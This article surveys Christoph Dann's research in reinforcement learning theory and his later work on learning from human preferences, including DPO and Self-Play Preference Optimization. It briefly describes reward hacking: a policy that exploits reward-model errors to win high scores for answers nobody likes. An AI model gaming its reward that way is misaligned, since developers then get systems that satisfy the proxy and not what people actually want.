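# Christoph Dann: from reinforcement learning theory to learning from human preferences

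## Dann's career and the basics of reinforcement learning

Christoph Dann, a computer scientist from Frankfurt am Main, is a research scientist at Google Research. He works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For most of his career he has proved theorems about how much experience an agent needs before it acts well, and how much reward it loses while learning. Since January 2024 he has also co-written papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of which output is better as the training signal.

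RLHF is the main reason his work bears on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Developers use it to shape how chatbots answer, but it can go wrong because people disagree, their comparisons cover only a small part of what a model could write, and strong optimisation tends to exploit errors in the score being maximised. Dann and his co-authors mostly study what guarantees a training method can still offer under those conditions.

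### From Darmstadt to Google

Dann studied at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where he submitted his master's thesis in April 2014. His first paper, *Pottics* (2012), proposed a model for labelling the objects in a photograph. He wrote it with Stefan Roth, also at Darmstadt; Peter Gehler of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems; and Sebastian Nowozin of Microsoft Research in Cambridge.

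By May 2013 he had turned to RL and submitted a 75-page survey with Gerhard Neumann and Jan Peters, who later examined his thesis. *Policy Evaluation with Temporal Differences* (Dann, Neumann and Peters, 2014) compared nine methods for predicting how much reward an agent will collect if it follows a fixed policy, or rule for choosing actions. Earlier authors had usually tested a new method only against the methods most similar to it, so a common set of benchmarks was useful.

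The first half of the master's thesis covers the same material. The second half grew out of a visit to the Aerospace Controls Laboratory at MIT, where Alborz Geramifard and Jonathan How supervised Dann. Geramifard had developed an algorithm that builds its own description of the agent's situation as it learns. In *Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Differences*, Dann (2014) showed that the newest version of this algorithm could settle on a wrong answer. He proposed a replacement that provably reaches the right answer under mild assumptions and that also performed better in his experiments.

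In 2014 Dann moved to the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, with Emma Brunskill as his doctoral adviser. Brunskill was an assistant professor there before she went to Stanford, according to her profile at the King Center on Global Development. Her research centres on RL.

Dann kept up his connection with Microsoft during his doctorate. *Bayesian Time-of-Flight for Realtime Shape, Illumination and Albedo* (Adam, Dann and colleagues, 2015), written again with Nowozin, presents a probabilistic model for a depth camera. *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) examines how much an outsider can learn about an agent's memory by watching it act. The three researchers trained agents on 49 Atari games and recorded 10,000 plays of each game. Every agent could see the last four frames of its game. The researchers estimated how much each older frame helps to predict the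 agent's next action once the newer frames are known, and found that the use of memory differed sharply from game to game. They also proved that any agent that behaves the same way must have at least as much memory as the sum of these quantities, whatever its internal design.

A third Microsoft collaboration included Alekh Agarwal, who became one of Dann's most important co-authors. In *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) studied agents that see something complicated, such as a camera image, while a much simpler hidden state determines what happens. An algorithm for this setting can learn from little experience but still need an impractical amount of computation. They found algorithms that avoid this problem when the hidden state changes deterministically. When it changes at random, they proved that the only known method with modest data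 needs cannot run on standard optimisation routines alone.

Dann interned at Google Cloud AI Research in the summer of 2018, working with Lihong Li and Wei Wei. That November, they and Brunskill posted a paper on policy certificates, which are bounds that an agent gives on its own performance before it acts. Dann defended his doctoral thesis, *Strategic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, in September 2019, and it is catalogued as Dann (2020). Strategic exploration means choosing actions for what the agent can learn from their outcomes, rather than at random.

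He joined Google Research as a research scientist in October 2019. The alumni list of Brunskill's group at Stanford gives his first post after the doctorate as "Google AI NYC", while his own website listed him in Zurich in December 2025, so he probably began in New York and moved later. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, May 2026) gives his affiliation as Google Research without naming a city.

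### Collaborators and the turn to preferences

Dann wrote almost all of his papers with others. Brunskill co-wrote most of his doctoral papers on learning guarantees. Li, then at Google, joined him again as a co-author only on the certificates paper. Mehryar Mohri works at Google Research and New York University's Courant Institute. In *Competing Against Adaptive Agents by Minimizing Counterfactual Notions of Regret*, Marinov (2021) thanks Mohri for introducing him to Google's learning theory group in New York and lists Dann among his own co-authors. Yishay Mansour, of Tel Aviv University and Google Research, has written with Dann and Mohri since 2020. Julian Zimmert and Chen-Yu Wei (a different person from Wei Wei) worked with Dann on algorithms that handle both ordinary randomness and an adversary who tampers with the rewards. One of their papers on this won an award in 2022.

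Author order is a poor guide to who did what. Dann is listed first on all three of his 2023 papers with Wei and Zimmert, but this is also the alphabetical order. Many of his papers with Mansour and Mohri list authors alphabetically too.

Dann began publishing on human preferences in January 2024, according to the entry *Christoph Dann* in the bibliography dblp. None of his seven conference papers from 2023 was about preferences, though one, written with Mansour and Mohri, examined where rewards come from. It showed that an agent can learn faster from several alternative descriptions of its task, provided that all of them agree on the best policy. The first preference paper, with Gokul Swamy as lead author, introduced Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). Four more papers on preferences or on fine-tuning language models followed by March 2025. Agarwal, who had resumed working with Dann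 in 2023, co-wrote four of these five papers.

Dann also continued to work on pure theory. In June 2024, he, Mansour, Mohri and two others posted a paper on Blackwell approachability, a theory of repeated games in which a player tries to steer several average payoffs into a target region. The 2026 paper on simulators is also mainly theoretical, although Dann and colleagues connect it to RLHF. On his Google Research profile page, *Christoph Dann*, he describes his focus as "fundamental questions in reinforcement learning" and efficient algorithms for decisions under uncertainty. He doesn't mention AI risk there or explain why he began working on learning from preferences.

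### Reinforcement learning in a clinic

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses drug treatment as an example, where each patient is one *episode*, or attempt at the task. Suppose a clinic treats patients for high blood pressure, one after another, and sees each three times after the first prescription. The *state* is what the doctor knows at the time, such as the latest reading and any side effects. The *action* is the prescription. The *reward* is 1 if the pressure is under control at the next visit and 0 if it is not. A *policy* might be "start with drug A, and switch to drug B if the first visit goes badly". The record of one patient's states and actions is a *trajectory*, and the *return* is the total reward for that patient, here between 0 and 3.

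Actions have delayed effects. A high dose may give good results at the first visit but cause side effects that spoil the next two, so the clinic has to judge a prescription by everything that follows it. The value function, the subject of Dann's 2014 survey, accounts for these later effects. It gives, for each state, the reward expected from following a given policy from then on.

One could estimate it by following many patients to the end and averaging, but returns vary a great deal from patient to patient. Temporal-difference methods use a shortcut. Say the clinic expects a new patient to have 1.8 good visits. The first visit goes well, which is a reward of 1, and from the patient's new state the clinic expects another 1.3. That makes 2.3, so the original estimate looks 0.5 too low and the method nudges it upwards. In symbols the correction is proportional to

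r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the old and new states, and γ is a discount on future rewards (1 in this example). The shortcut cuts the variance of the estimate drastically. It can also introduce a bias, because the method corrects one guess with the help of another.

Two difficulties from the survey come up throughout Dann's later work. The first is the number of states. Dann and colleagues give the example of an agent on a 15-by-15 grid, which has 225 states. Adding nine other moving objects raises the number to about 3 × 10²³. No agent can visit them all, so it has to generalise from the states it has seen. The second difficulty is that the data often come from a different policy from the one under study, as when the clinic tries to predict the effect of a new treatment rule from old records. Several long-used methods could become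 unstable in this case.

So far the policy has stayed fixed. A learning agent also has to improve it, and for that it needs *exploration*: it must sometimes try actions whose results it does not yet know. Suppose, ignoring side effects, that drug A controls blood pressure at 60% of visits and the untested drug B would do so at 80%. Always giving A has an expected return of 1.8, and always giving B has one of 2.4. The *optimality gap* of the first policy is the difference, 0.6. *Regret* is the sum of the gaps over all patients so far:

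Regret after T patients = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T,

where Δ₁ is the gap of the policy that the clinic used for the first patient, and so on. A clinic that never tries B has a regret of 60 after a hundred patients, or 60 good visits lost on average.

Trying B is risky, however. If B works at only 40% of visits, testing it on ten patients results in six fewer good visits than giving them A. With so few patients, the worse drug could also look better by luck, and the clinic may then settle on it for good. A sensible algorithm tests an option for as long as it could plausibly be the best one, then drops it. Theorists call an algorithm *no-regret* if its average regret per round falls to zero over time. They also study *sample complexity*, the amount of experience an algorithm needs to reach a given quality, which in the clinic would be a number of patients.

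The clinic cannot calculate its regret from its records. They contain the returns of the patients it treated, but regret depends on expected returns that the clinic does not know, including that of the best policy. Dann and colleagues point out that performance can even drop sharply in the middle of learning, when the agent starts to explore a new part of the state space. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, which is why a mathematical guarantee made in advance is useful to a user.

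### From rewards to human preferences

In the clinic, the reward comes from a blood pressure reading. No similar instrument measures the quality of a chatbot's answer to a question about grief, or of a summary of a long report. People struggle to score such texts consistently out of ten, but they can usually say which of two they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into a training signal. In its simplest form, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the language model is the policy.

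The standard version has two steps. First, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people to choose between them, and fit a *reward model* that gives every answer a single score. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores mean an even split. Fitting consists of adjusting the scores until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible.

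In the second step, the developers train the language model with RL to write answers that score highly. They normally subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model they started with, so the quantity to maximise is

expected score − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets its weight. The penalty is included because the reward model is only an estimate, likely to be most accurate for answers similar to those that people compared. A policy that produces very different answers can get high scores for ones that nobody would like, which researchers call reward hacking. Dann and colleagues treat it as one case of a wider problem, "proxy hacking", which also includes robots exploiting small errors in a simulated world and then failing in the real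 one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the second step has an exact solution on paper. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. One can run this formula backwards and express the score in terms of the policy:

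r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy, π_ref the starting model and Z(x) the rescaling factor. Z(x) is very hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so Z(x) cancels. The resulting formula for the probability of each human choice contains only the policy and the starting model. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, much like an ordinary classifier, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

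This makes training simpler, since there is no second model to fit and no need to generate new answers during training. But basic DPO learns only from the pairs already in the dataset, which again raises the problem of learning from a different policy's data. In the abstract of a 2025 paper on Google Research's site, Agarwal, Dann and Teodor Marinov list coverage, or how well the data include the outputs that a good policy would produce, among the properties that affect the quality of the result. Unlike SPO, DPO also assumes that a single score per answer can explain people's choices.

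## Performance guarantees for agents that learn by trial and error

Dann spent most of his doctorate proving upper limits on how much a learner such as the clinic can lose. He and his co-authors lowered these limits. They also changed what a guarantee covers, because the standard guarantees allowed behaviour that no hospital would accept.

### Counting bad episodes

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound puts a fixed limit on the number of mistakes, which are episodes whose optimality gap exceeds an accuracy ε that the user chooses. If the clinic sets ε = 0.1, it makes a mistake whenever it treats a patient under a rule that yields, on average, over 0.1 fewer good visits than the best rule. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability that the user also chooses. The limit depends on the number of states S, actions A and steps per episode H.

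Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks with a fixed number of steps, such as tutoring a student until an exam. Their algorithm, UCFH, keeps a set of all the models of the environment that fit the data so far. It finds the policy that would do best in the most favourable of these models, and follows it. This is "optimism in the face of uncertainty": either the policy turns out as good as hoped, or the disappointing results rule out some of the models. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that UCFH has at most about

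S²AH² / ε²

bad episodes, and that in the hardest environments every algorithm needs at least about SAH² / ε².

Earlier upper bounds grew at least as fast as H³. The improvement comes from using a bound on the variance of the return. Because the return lies between 0 and H, its variance cannot exceed H². The uncertainty therefore cannot be large at every step.

The lower bound was the first for this setting. Its proof uses an environment designed to be hard to learn, where the first step leads at random to one of many states. In each of these, one unknown action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. The number of trials needed to tell two such actions apart is proportional to one over the square of the difference between their probabilities, which is why the bound contains ε². The agent has to do this separately in a sizable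 fraction of the states.

The two bounds differ by a factor of S, so in a task with 100 states, the true requirement could lie anywhere in a hundredfold range.

### Uniform-PAC

A PAC bound doesn't count mistakes smaller than ε. Suppose an agent has an optimality gap of 0.05 in each of a million episodes. At ε = 0.1, none of these gaps count as mistakes, yet the agent's regret is 50,000. This happens in practice because many PAC algorithms, including UCFH, stop learning once they are accurate enough.

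Regret measures that loss but doesn't show whether the mistakes ever stop. Suppose the clinic uses the best rule for every patient except numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, who get the worst treatment available. After a million patients, 1,000 have had the worst treatment. Regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of episodes, and in most problems of this kind no algorithm can guarantee a slower rate. The clinic's method therefore counts as no-regret, the property that Dann's later work on preferences relies on, even though the clinic never stops mistreating patients. Regret also doesn't distinguish a few severe complications from many mild side effects.

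Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, dealt with both problems by bounding the mistakes at every ε at once. Let N_ε be the number of episodes whose gap exceeds ε. An algorithm is Uniform-PAC if

P(N_ε > F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ)) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ,

where F is a polynomial. Neither of the two agents above qualifies. The first has infinitely many errors at ε = 0.04 if it carries on, and the second has infinitely many at any ε below the gap of the worst treatment. A Uniform-PAC agent's gap must shrink to zero, with probability at least 1 − δ.

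Low regret also follows. If at most K/ε² episodes have a gap above ε, for every ε, then the k-th largest gap is at most √(K/k). Summing these gaps over T episodes gives a regret of at most 2√(KT). An ordinary PAC bound of the same form only guarantees regret of order T^(2/3), and only when T suits the chosen ε. Ignoring constants, the regret bound for a million episodes is then 10,000 instead of 1,000.

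The small probability δ matters here because an agent that stops testing may repeat an error in every later episode, like the clinic that settles on the worse drug by bad luck. Uniform-PAC allows for this with probability δ, and in that case the user has no guarantee. Dann and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can make finitely many errors at small ε and still have *expected* regret that always grows more slowly than T.

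Their algorithm, UBEV, is also optimistic. For each action it estimates the immediate reward and the value of what follows, adds a margin for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest total. The important change is in the margin. Algorithms with good regret typically used one proportional to √(log T / n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. If the agent leaves an action alone, n stays the same while T grows, so the margin widens until the action looks attractive again. The agent therefore returns to bad actions forever. PAC algorithms had margins that were valid for only a limited number of updates, so they had to stop learning. UBEV's margin is proportional to

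√((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n),

which does not contain T. It is based on the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from the true value over an endless sequence of observations. All of these intervals hold at all times, with high probability, so the agent can keep using new data and still give up on bad actions.

In tests with 5, 50 and 200 states, UBEV learned much faster than a rival algorithm that was nearly identical except for the margin. For small ε, UBEV's bound is of order SAH⁴/ε², which is within a factor of H of the best possible when the rules of the environment may change from step to step.

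### Policy certificates

A limit on the total number of bad episodes is little help to a doctor about to treat a particular patient, because it doesn't identify which episodes will be bad. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann and colleagues require the algorithm to output a range for the policy's expected return and an upper limit on its optimality gap before every episode. A person can step in if these aren't good enough.

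An algorithm could meet this requirement trivially by always giving the widest possible range, which for the clinic is 0 to 3. The stronger version of the definition therefore also limits, for every ε, how many certificates may exceed ε. Again with probability 1 − δ, the true gap never exceeds the certificate, so any algorithm that satisfies this version is also Uniform-PAC.

Their main algorithm, ORLC, works backwards from the last step of the episode and computes two values for each state and action:

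upper value = average reward + average upper value of the next state + margin

lower value = average reward + average lower value of the next state − margin

The agent chooses the action with the highest upper value. Suppose that for a new patient the upper value is 2.5 good visits and the lower value is 1.7. No policy can achieve more than 2.5 on average, and the current one achieves at least 1.7, so the gap between it and the best policy is at most 0.8. A clinic that tolerates a gap of only 0.5 would hand this patient to a senior doctor.

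The lower value also speeds up learning. The margin must be wider when the optimal value varies more between the possible next states. The optimal values are unknown, so the algorithm uses the upper values instead and adds an allowance for the error. Earlier researchers had to bound that error indirectly, through a series of cautious approximations. ORLC can bound it directly, by the difference between the lower and upper values, because the optimal value lies between them. As the two values converge, the allowance shrinks, and the agent wastes fewer episodes on options that look promising only because the margin is too wide. Andrea Zanette and Brunskill found a similar benefit at about the same time.

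The number of episodes in which ORLC's certificate exceeds ε is at most of order

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

where S, A and H again count the states, the actions and the steps per episode, and constants and logarithms are left out. The first term is the same as the lower bound from 2015. It is the larger of the two when ε is below 1/(SH), so for high accuracy ORLC closed the gap that UCFH had left. ORLC also learned faster than UBEV in simulations with 20 states and 4 actions.

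The bound can still be large for a small problem. With 10 states, 2 drugs, 3 visits and ε = 0.1, its two terms are 18,000 and 54,000, or 72,000 patients in total. This is a worst case, and a real clinic might need far fewer patients, but the clinic could wait a long time for a useful certificate.

The main simulation used a variant, ORLC-SI, that uses background information about each case, such as a patient's history. Dann and colleagues set up an environment with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps per episode, in which the rewards depended on this information. They ran it for 4 million episodes and made rare kinds of cases more common after the first 2 million. The policy suddenly performed worse, and the certificates jumped at the same time. The correlation between the certificate and the true gap, which was hidden from the algorithm, was 0.94.

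That is a strong result for detecting change, but a high correlation only means that the two rise and fall together. A second test, on single decisions with 40 options, gives a better idea of how common false alarms are. The correlation was 0.88, but when the certificate exceeded 0.2, the true gap did so in just over 42% of cases, so more than half of the alarms at that threshold would have been false. A false alarm is safer than a missed problem, although staff may start to ignore a warning that is usually wrong. ORLC-SI also lacks the bound given above. Its guarantee limits only the sum of the certificates, and in some environments it keeps issuing large ones forever.

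How close the paper comes to the goal in its subtitle, *Towards Accountable Reinforcement Learning*, depends on two assumptions. The first is that the state space is small. ORLC counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, which is feasible with 10 states but not with the 3 × 10²³ of the grid example in Dann's survey. Almost every state in that example would be new to the agent, so a certificate would be valid but give almost no information.

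The second assumption, that the model is correct, is more dangerous because it can fail without any sign. Suppose a drug's effect depends on kidney function, which the clinic does not record. If more patients with kidney disease start to arrive, the old averages no longer apply, but the certificate stays narrow because there are many past observations, and it would falsely reassure a doctor who ought to intervene. The simulation does not test this case, because ORLC-SI could observe the information whose distribution changed, and the rewards depended on it in the way the algorithm assumed.

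Certificates also describe average performance, so an individual patient can do badly under a policy with an excellent certificate. Dann and colleagues left continuous states and measures of risk to future work. The Uniform-PAC paper had already called learning in large problems with imperfect models a "major long-standing open challenge". For now, the claim of accountability is convincing for small tasks that the designers understand well.

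### Learning from corrupted data

So far the environment has followed fixed rules. In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) let an adversary change both the rewards and the transitions between states, choosing each change based on everything that has already happened. In the clinic, someone might falsify blood pressure readings, or a supplier might ship mislabelled pills for a few months. The total corruption C is the sum, over all episodes, of how far the changes shift the correct one-step predictions. Regret still measures performance against the best policy under the true rules.

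Even a small share of corrupted episodes can make an ordinary algorithm fail. If the bad data come early, a good drug looks useless and the agent stops trying it. When the total amount of corruption, C, is known, the algorithm can widen its margins of error enough to cover it, though it then has to explore more. But C is rarely known, and guessing too low leaves the algorithm vulnerable, while guessing too high makes it explore more than it needs to.

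Wei and colleagues therefore run several copies of a robust algorithm, called base algorithms, each designed for a different amount of corruption. Ignoring constants, with T = 1,000,000 the first is designed for C up to about √T, or 1,000, and each of the others for twice as much as the one before. In each episode, the method picks one at random, choosing the first slightly more than half of the time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. An algorithm that runs in an eighth of the episodes is exposed to only about an eighth of the corruption, so it can use much smaller margins than its nominal C would require. This keeps the performance lost to wider margins roughly equal across the base algorithms.

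The method next checks which base algorithms are designed for too little corruption. Since it cannot observe their regret, it compares their rewards, scaled for how often each one ran. If every design level is high enough, each algorithm's regret stays within a known limit, so the scaled rewards cannot be far apart. If an algorithm designed for less corruption has a scaled reward too far below that of one designed for more, its level must be too low. The method then removes the base algorithm with the lowest level and restarts with the rest. With C = 2,000, it might discard the algorithm designed for about 1,000, but with high probability it would keep the one designed for about 2,000.

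The idea of running such algorithms side by side came from Lykouris and colleagues, whose *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* gave the first regret bound growing more slowly than T for this kind of problem with altered transitions. Their bound, however, contained C², as did a later one by Chen and colleagues, of order √T + C². Wei and colleagues reduced this to

√T + C,

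which matches a known lower bound in its dependence on T and C. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so regret over a million episodes cannot exceed a million. For T = 1,000,000 and C = 2,000, the new bound is about 3,000, with constants omitted. The older one is about 4 million, which is true of any algorithm whatever and so means nothing. It only becomes useful when C is below √T, or 1,000 here. Other earlier bounds did cover larger C but multiplied it by a power of T, and the best of them for this example, √((1 + C)T), comes to about 45,000.

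This result applies to small state spaces. For large problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Wei and colleagues achieved a √T + C bound only with an algorithm that requires an impractical amount of computation. Their computationally efficient algorithm has a bound of order √((1 + C)T).

The published version appeared at the 2022 International Conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT), which accepted 42 of 115 submissions, according to the proceedings editors, Dasgupta and Haghtalab (2022). The three authors probably won their 2022 award for this paper, though its entry in the proceedings lists no prize.

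### Best of both worlds

When an adversary sets the rewards, an agent generally can't do better than regret of order √T. When rewards are random and one option is clearly best, regret can grow as slowly as log T. Users often don't know which situation they are in. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) gives a general way to turn many algorithms with a worst-case guarantee into ones that do well in both. They report that the 2022 model-selection bounds, when applied to these problems, depend poorly on log T and on the amount of corruption, and that their new method improves both. Their *Best of Both Worlds Policy Optimization* (2023) obtains a similar result for policy optimisation, a popular family of methods that adjust the policy directly. Regret is of order √T with adversarial rewards and a power of log T with random ones, but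 the state space must again be small and the adversary cannot change the transitions.

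## Self-Play Preference Optimization: learning from comparisons without a reward model

A reward model gives every output a score, which puts all outputs in a single order, but the pooled preferences of many people may not have such an order. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) therefore drops the reward model and treats training as a game that a policy plays against itself. Gokul Swamy, the first author, did most of the work as a student researcher at Google. His co-authors were Dann, Rahul Kidambi and Alekh Agarwal of Google Research, and Steven Wu of Carnegie Mellon University.

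### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose people compare three answers, a, b and c, to the same prompt. They prefer a to b 80% of the time, b to c 60% of the time, and c to a 60% of the time. No set of scores fits this pattern, because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a.

This can happen even if nobody has circular preferences. Say 60% of people prefer a to b, another 20% prefer b to c, and the last 20% prefer c to a. If each person tosses a coin for the pairs they don't care about, the totals match those above. Swamy and colleagues built some of their test problems from groups like these.

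A reward model still has to rank the answers. When fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks a first, c second and b last. It predicts that people will choose a over c 57% of the time, but they choose c 60% of the time. A policy that maximises this score always answers a, and it loses to a policy that always answers c. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't solve the problem. If the starting model gives all three answers equal probability, the trained policy is more likely to answer a than c, whatever the weight of the penalty. DPO has the same flaw because it relies on the same formula.

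The paper compares reward models to the Copeland winner, which in voting theory is normally the option with the most pairwise victories. In this example each answer has one victory, so all three tie. But the paper's formula adds up the margins of victory. When the margins are not all-or-nothing, this amounts to a different rule, Borda's, which picks a, as the reward model does.

### The minimax winner

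Swamy and colleagues aim instead for a *minimax winner*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The concept comes from voting theory in the 1960s, and the policy may choose at random. In the example it plays a, b and c with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Counting identical answers as a tie, its win rates are:

against a: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.5

against b: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5

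against c: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5

This mixture ties with every answer, and therefore with every mixture of answers. In a three-way cycle, the probability of each answer is proportional to the margin between the other two. Answer c gets the highest probability because only answer b beats it, and b loses so heavily to answer a that choosing answer a 20% of the time is enough to cancel b's advantage over c.

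A minimax winner always exists. If a reward function explains people's choices, the minimax winner is the best policy under that reward.

### One learner instead of two

The method starts from a preference function, which converts the probability that people prefer output x to output y into a margin between −1 and 1:

P(x, y) = 2 × Pr(x preferred to y) − 1.

An 80% preference becomes 0.6. Swapping the outputs only changes the sign, so P(y, x) = −P(x, y). Mathematicians call such a function *antisymmetric*.

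Two policies can play a game in which each tries to produce the preferred output. If both use a no-regret algorithm, then by a standard theorem their average policies approach an equilibrium, which in this game is a minimax winner. But training two neural networks against each other tends to be unstable and requires keeping both in memory.

Antisymmetry makes the second network unnecessary. In each round, the first learner tries to beat the second learner's current policy, and the second tries to beat the first's. If they start with the same policy, they face the same problem and make the same update, so they are still identical in the next round, and in every round after that. (If the algorithm makes random choices, the two can share them.) One learner can therefore play both sides. Its reward for a trajectory ξ is

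r(ξ) = average of P(ξ, ξ′) over trajectories ξ′ from its own current policy,

which is its win rate on a scale from −1 to 1.

This reward changes whenever the policy does. While the policy mostly answers a, c earns the highest reward, but once c becomes common, b does better. The learner therefore needs a guarantee that holds when rewards keep shifting, much as the adversarial rewards do in Dann's work with Wei and Zimmert.

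The main theorem states that after T rounds the average of all the policies is a minimax winner up to an error of

2 Reg(T) / T,

where Reg(T) is the regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight. The reason is fairly simple. A policy always ties with itself, so the learner's own expected reward is zero in every round. Its regret is then just the total margin by which the best fixed policy would have beaten it. Dividing by T gives that policy's margin over the average policy, and the factor of 2 counts both sides of the game. If the regret after 10,000 rounds is 200, no policy beats the average by a margin of more than 0.02, which is a win rate of 51%.

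After T rounds on a task with H steps and A actions, the error of the theoretical algorithm is at most 8H√(ln A / T). For the clinic with three visits and two drugs, it takes about 40,000 rounds for this bound to guarantee that no policy beats the average more than 52.5% of the time, even if the expected rewards in each round are known exactly.

Learning is faster when one policy is clearly best. If it beats every other policy by a margin of at least Δ, and no margin among the others exceeds Δ, the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. Halving the error then takes about twice as many rounds instead of four times as many. But this bound also grows with the number of possible policies, so it is of little use for a language model.

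The practical version of SPO needs only a small change to an ordinary RL program:

1. Run the current policy once and record the trajectory.
2. Compare it with a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100 of them, and use the average result as its reward.
3. Divide this reward equally among the steps, which doesn't change which policies are best.
4. Update the policy with a standard RL algorithm, add the new trajectory to the queue and drop the oldest.

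The comparisons can come from people, a program or a *preference model*, which takes two outputs and predicts which one people would prefer. Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent cyclic preferences.

### Experiments without a language model

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, using a program to make all the comparisons. They compared it with a method that trained a reward model and kept updating it with new comparisons. This was a demanding baseline, because freezing the reward model partway through training consistently made that method's results worse.

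The first test had three options and three groups of simulated raters, with group sizes that varied from run to run. Over 50 million steps, SPO's average choices almost exactly matched the minimax winner. The reward-model method usually ended up choosing a single option. Updating the reward model more often should in theory have helped, but it made learning unstable.

The second test used a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, on a flat surface. A trajectory lost to any other that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so every direction lost to some other direction. The preference function also rewarded distance from the centre, up to a radius of 10. Nobody could compute the exact minimax winner, but by symmetry it should favour no direction. During training the robot's final position moved in full circles with an average radius of about 10, as expected.

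Other tests had no cycles. On control tasks where the trajectory with the higher true reward always won, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model method, even though this should have been the ideal case for a reward model. SPO also used fewer comparisons here, 1 million against 2.5 million, though the researchers had not tuned either method to use fewer.

The researchers then flipped some of the comparisons at random. SPO kept up on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many noisy comparisons, while SPO uses each one largely as given. This is an important weakness, since human judgements are noisy. Training a preference model might average out noise in a similar way, but they left that to future work.

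In the last test, the agent had to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the reward from the last quarter of the episode under a limit. An agent that collects reward at a steady rate can collect at most four times the limit in total. SPO consistently exceeded that total by collecting more early on and then slowing down, whereas the reward-model method often did not. The reward model scored each step separately, which made it hard to represent a rule about one part of the episode. This is evidence that direct comparisons can help even when preferences contain no cycle.

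### Game-based training for language models

A month before the SPO paper appeared, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar game for language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They train a preference model and then look for the equilibrium of a game that penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, plays against a blend of its current policy and the starting model, whereas SPO plays only against its current policy.

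Munos and colleagues tried several versions on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. The judge chose summaries from pure self-play, the version closest to SPO, over those from standard RLHF in 48.9% of comparisons, and chose those from the best Nash-MD version over RLHF's in 59.8%. They did not present this as proof that their approach is better, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality.

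Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a method with almost the same name, SPPO, independently of SPO. (Yue Wu, its first author, is not the Steven Wu who worked on SPO.) For a single answer to a prompt, the two methods have the same ideal update:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × win rate against the current policy),

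where η sets the size of the step. They differ in how they approximate it. SPO passes the win rate to a general RL algorithm, which can be hard to run stably on a large language model. SPPO fits the policy directly, so that the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability is close to η × (win rate − ½). An answer that wins half its comparisons keeps its probability.

Wu and colleagues tested SPPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. After three rounds of training, Mistral 7B's win rate, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 17.1% to 28.5%. Repeated DPO reached 22.3% in the same set-up. Llama 3 8B rose from 22.9% to 38.8% with SPPO. The training signal came from a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters.

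A more recent test is less favourable to the theory. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization, another game-based method from 2024, which in practice repeats DPO on new answers from the model and on answers from a stronger teacher. Three rounds raised the adjusted win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. But GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, so the model may partly have learned to sound like GPT-4o. In separate runs, leaving out the teacher's answers removed over half the gain. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not test circular preferences.

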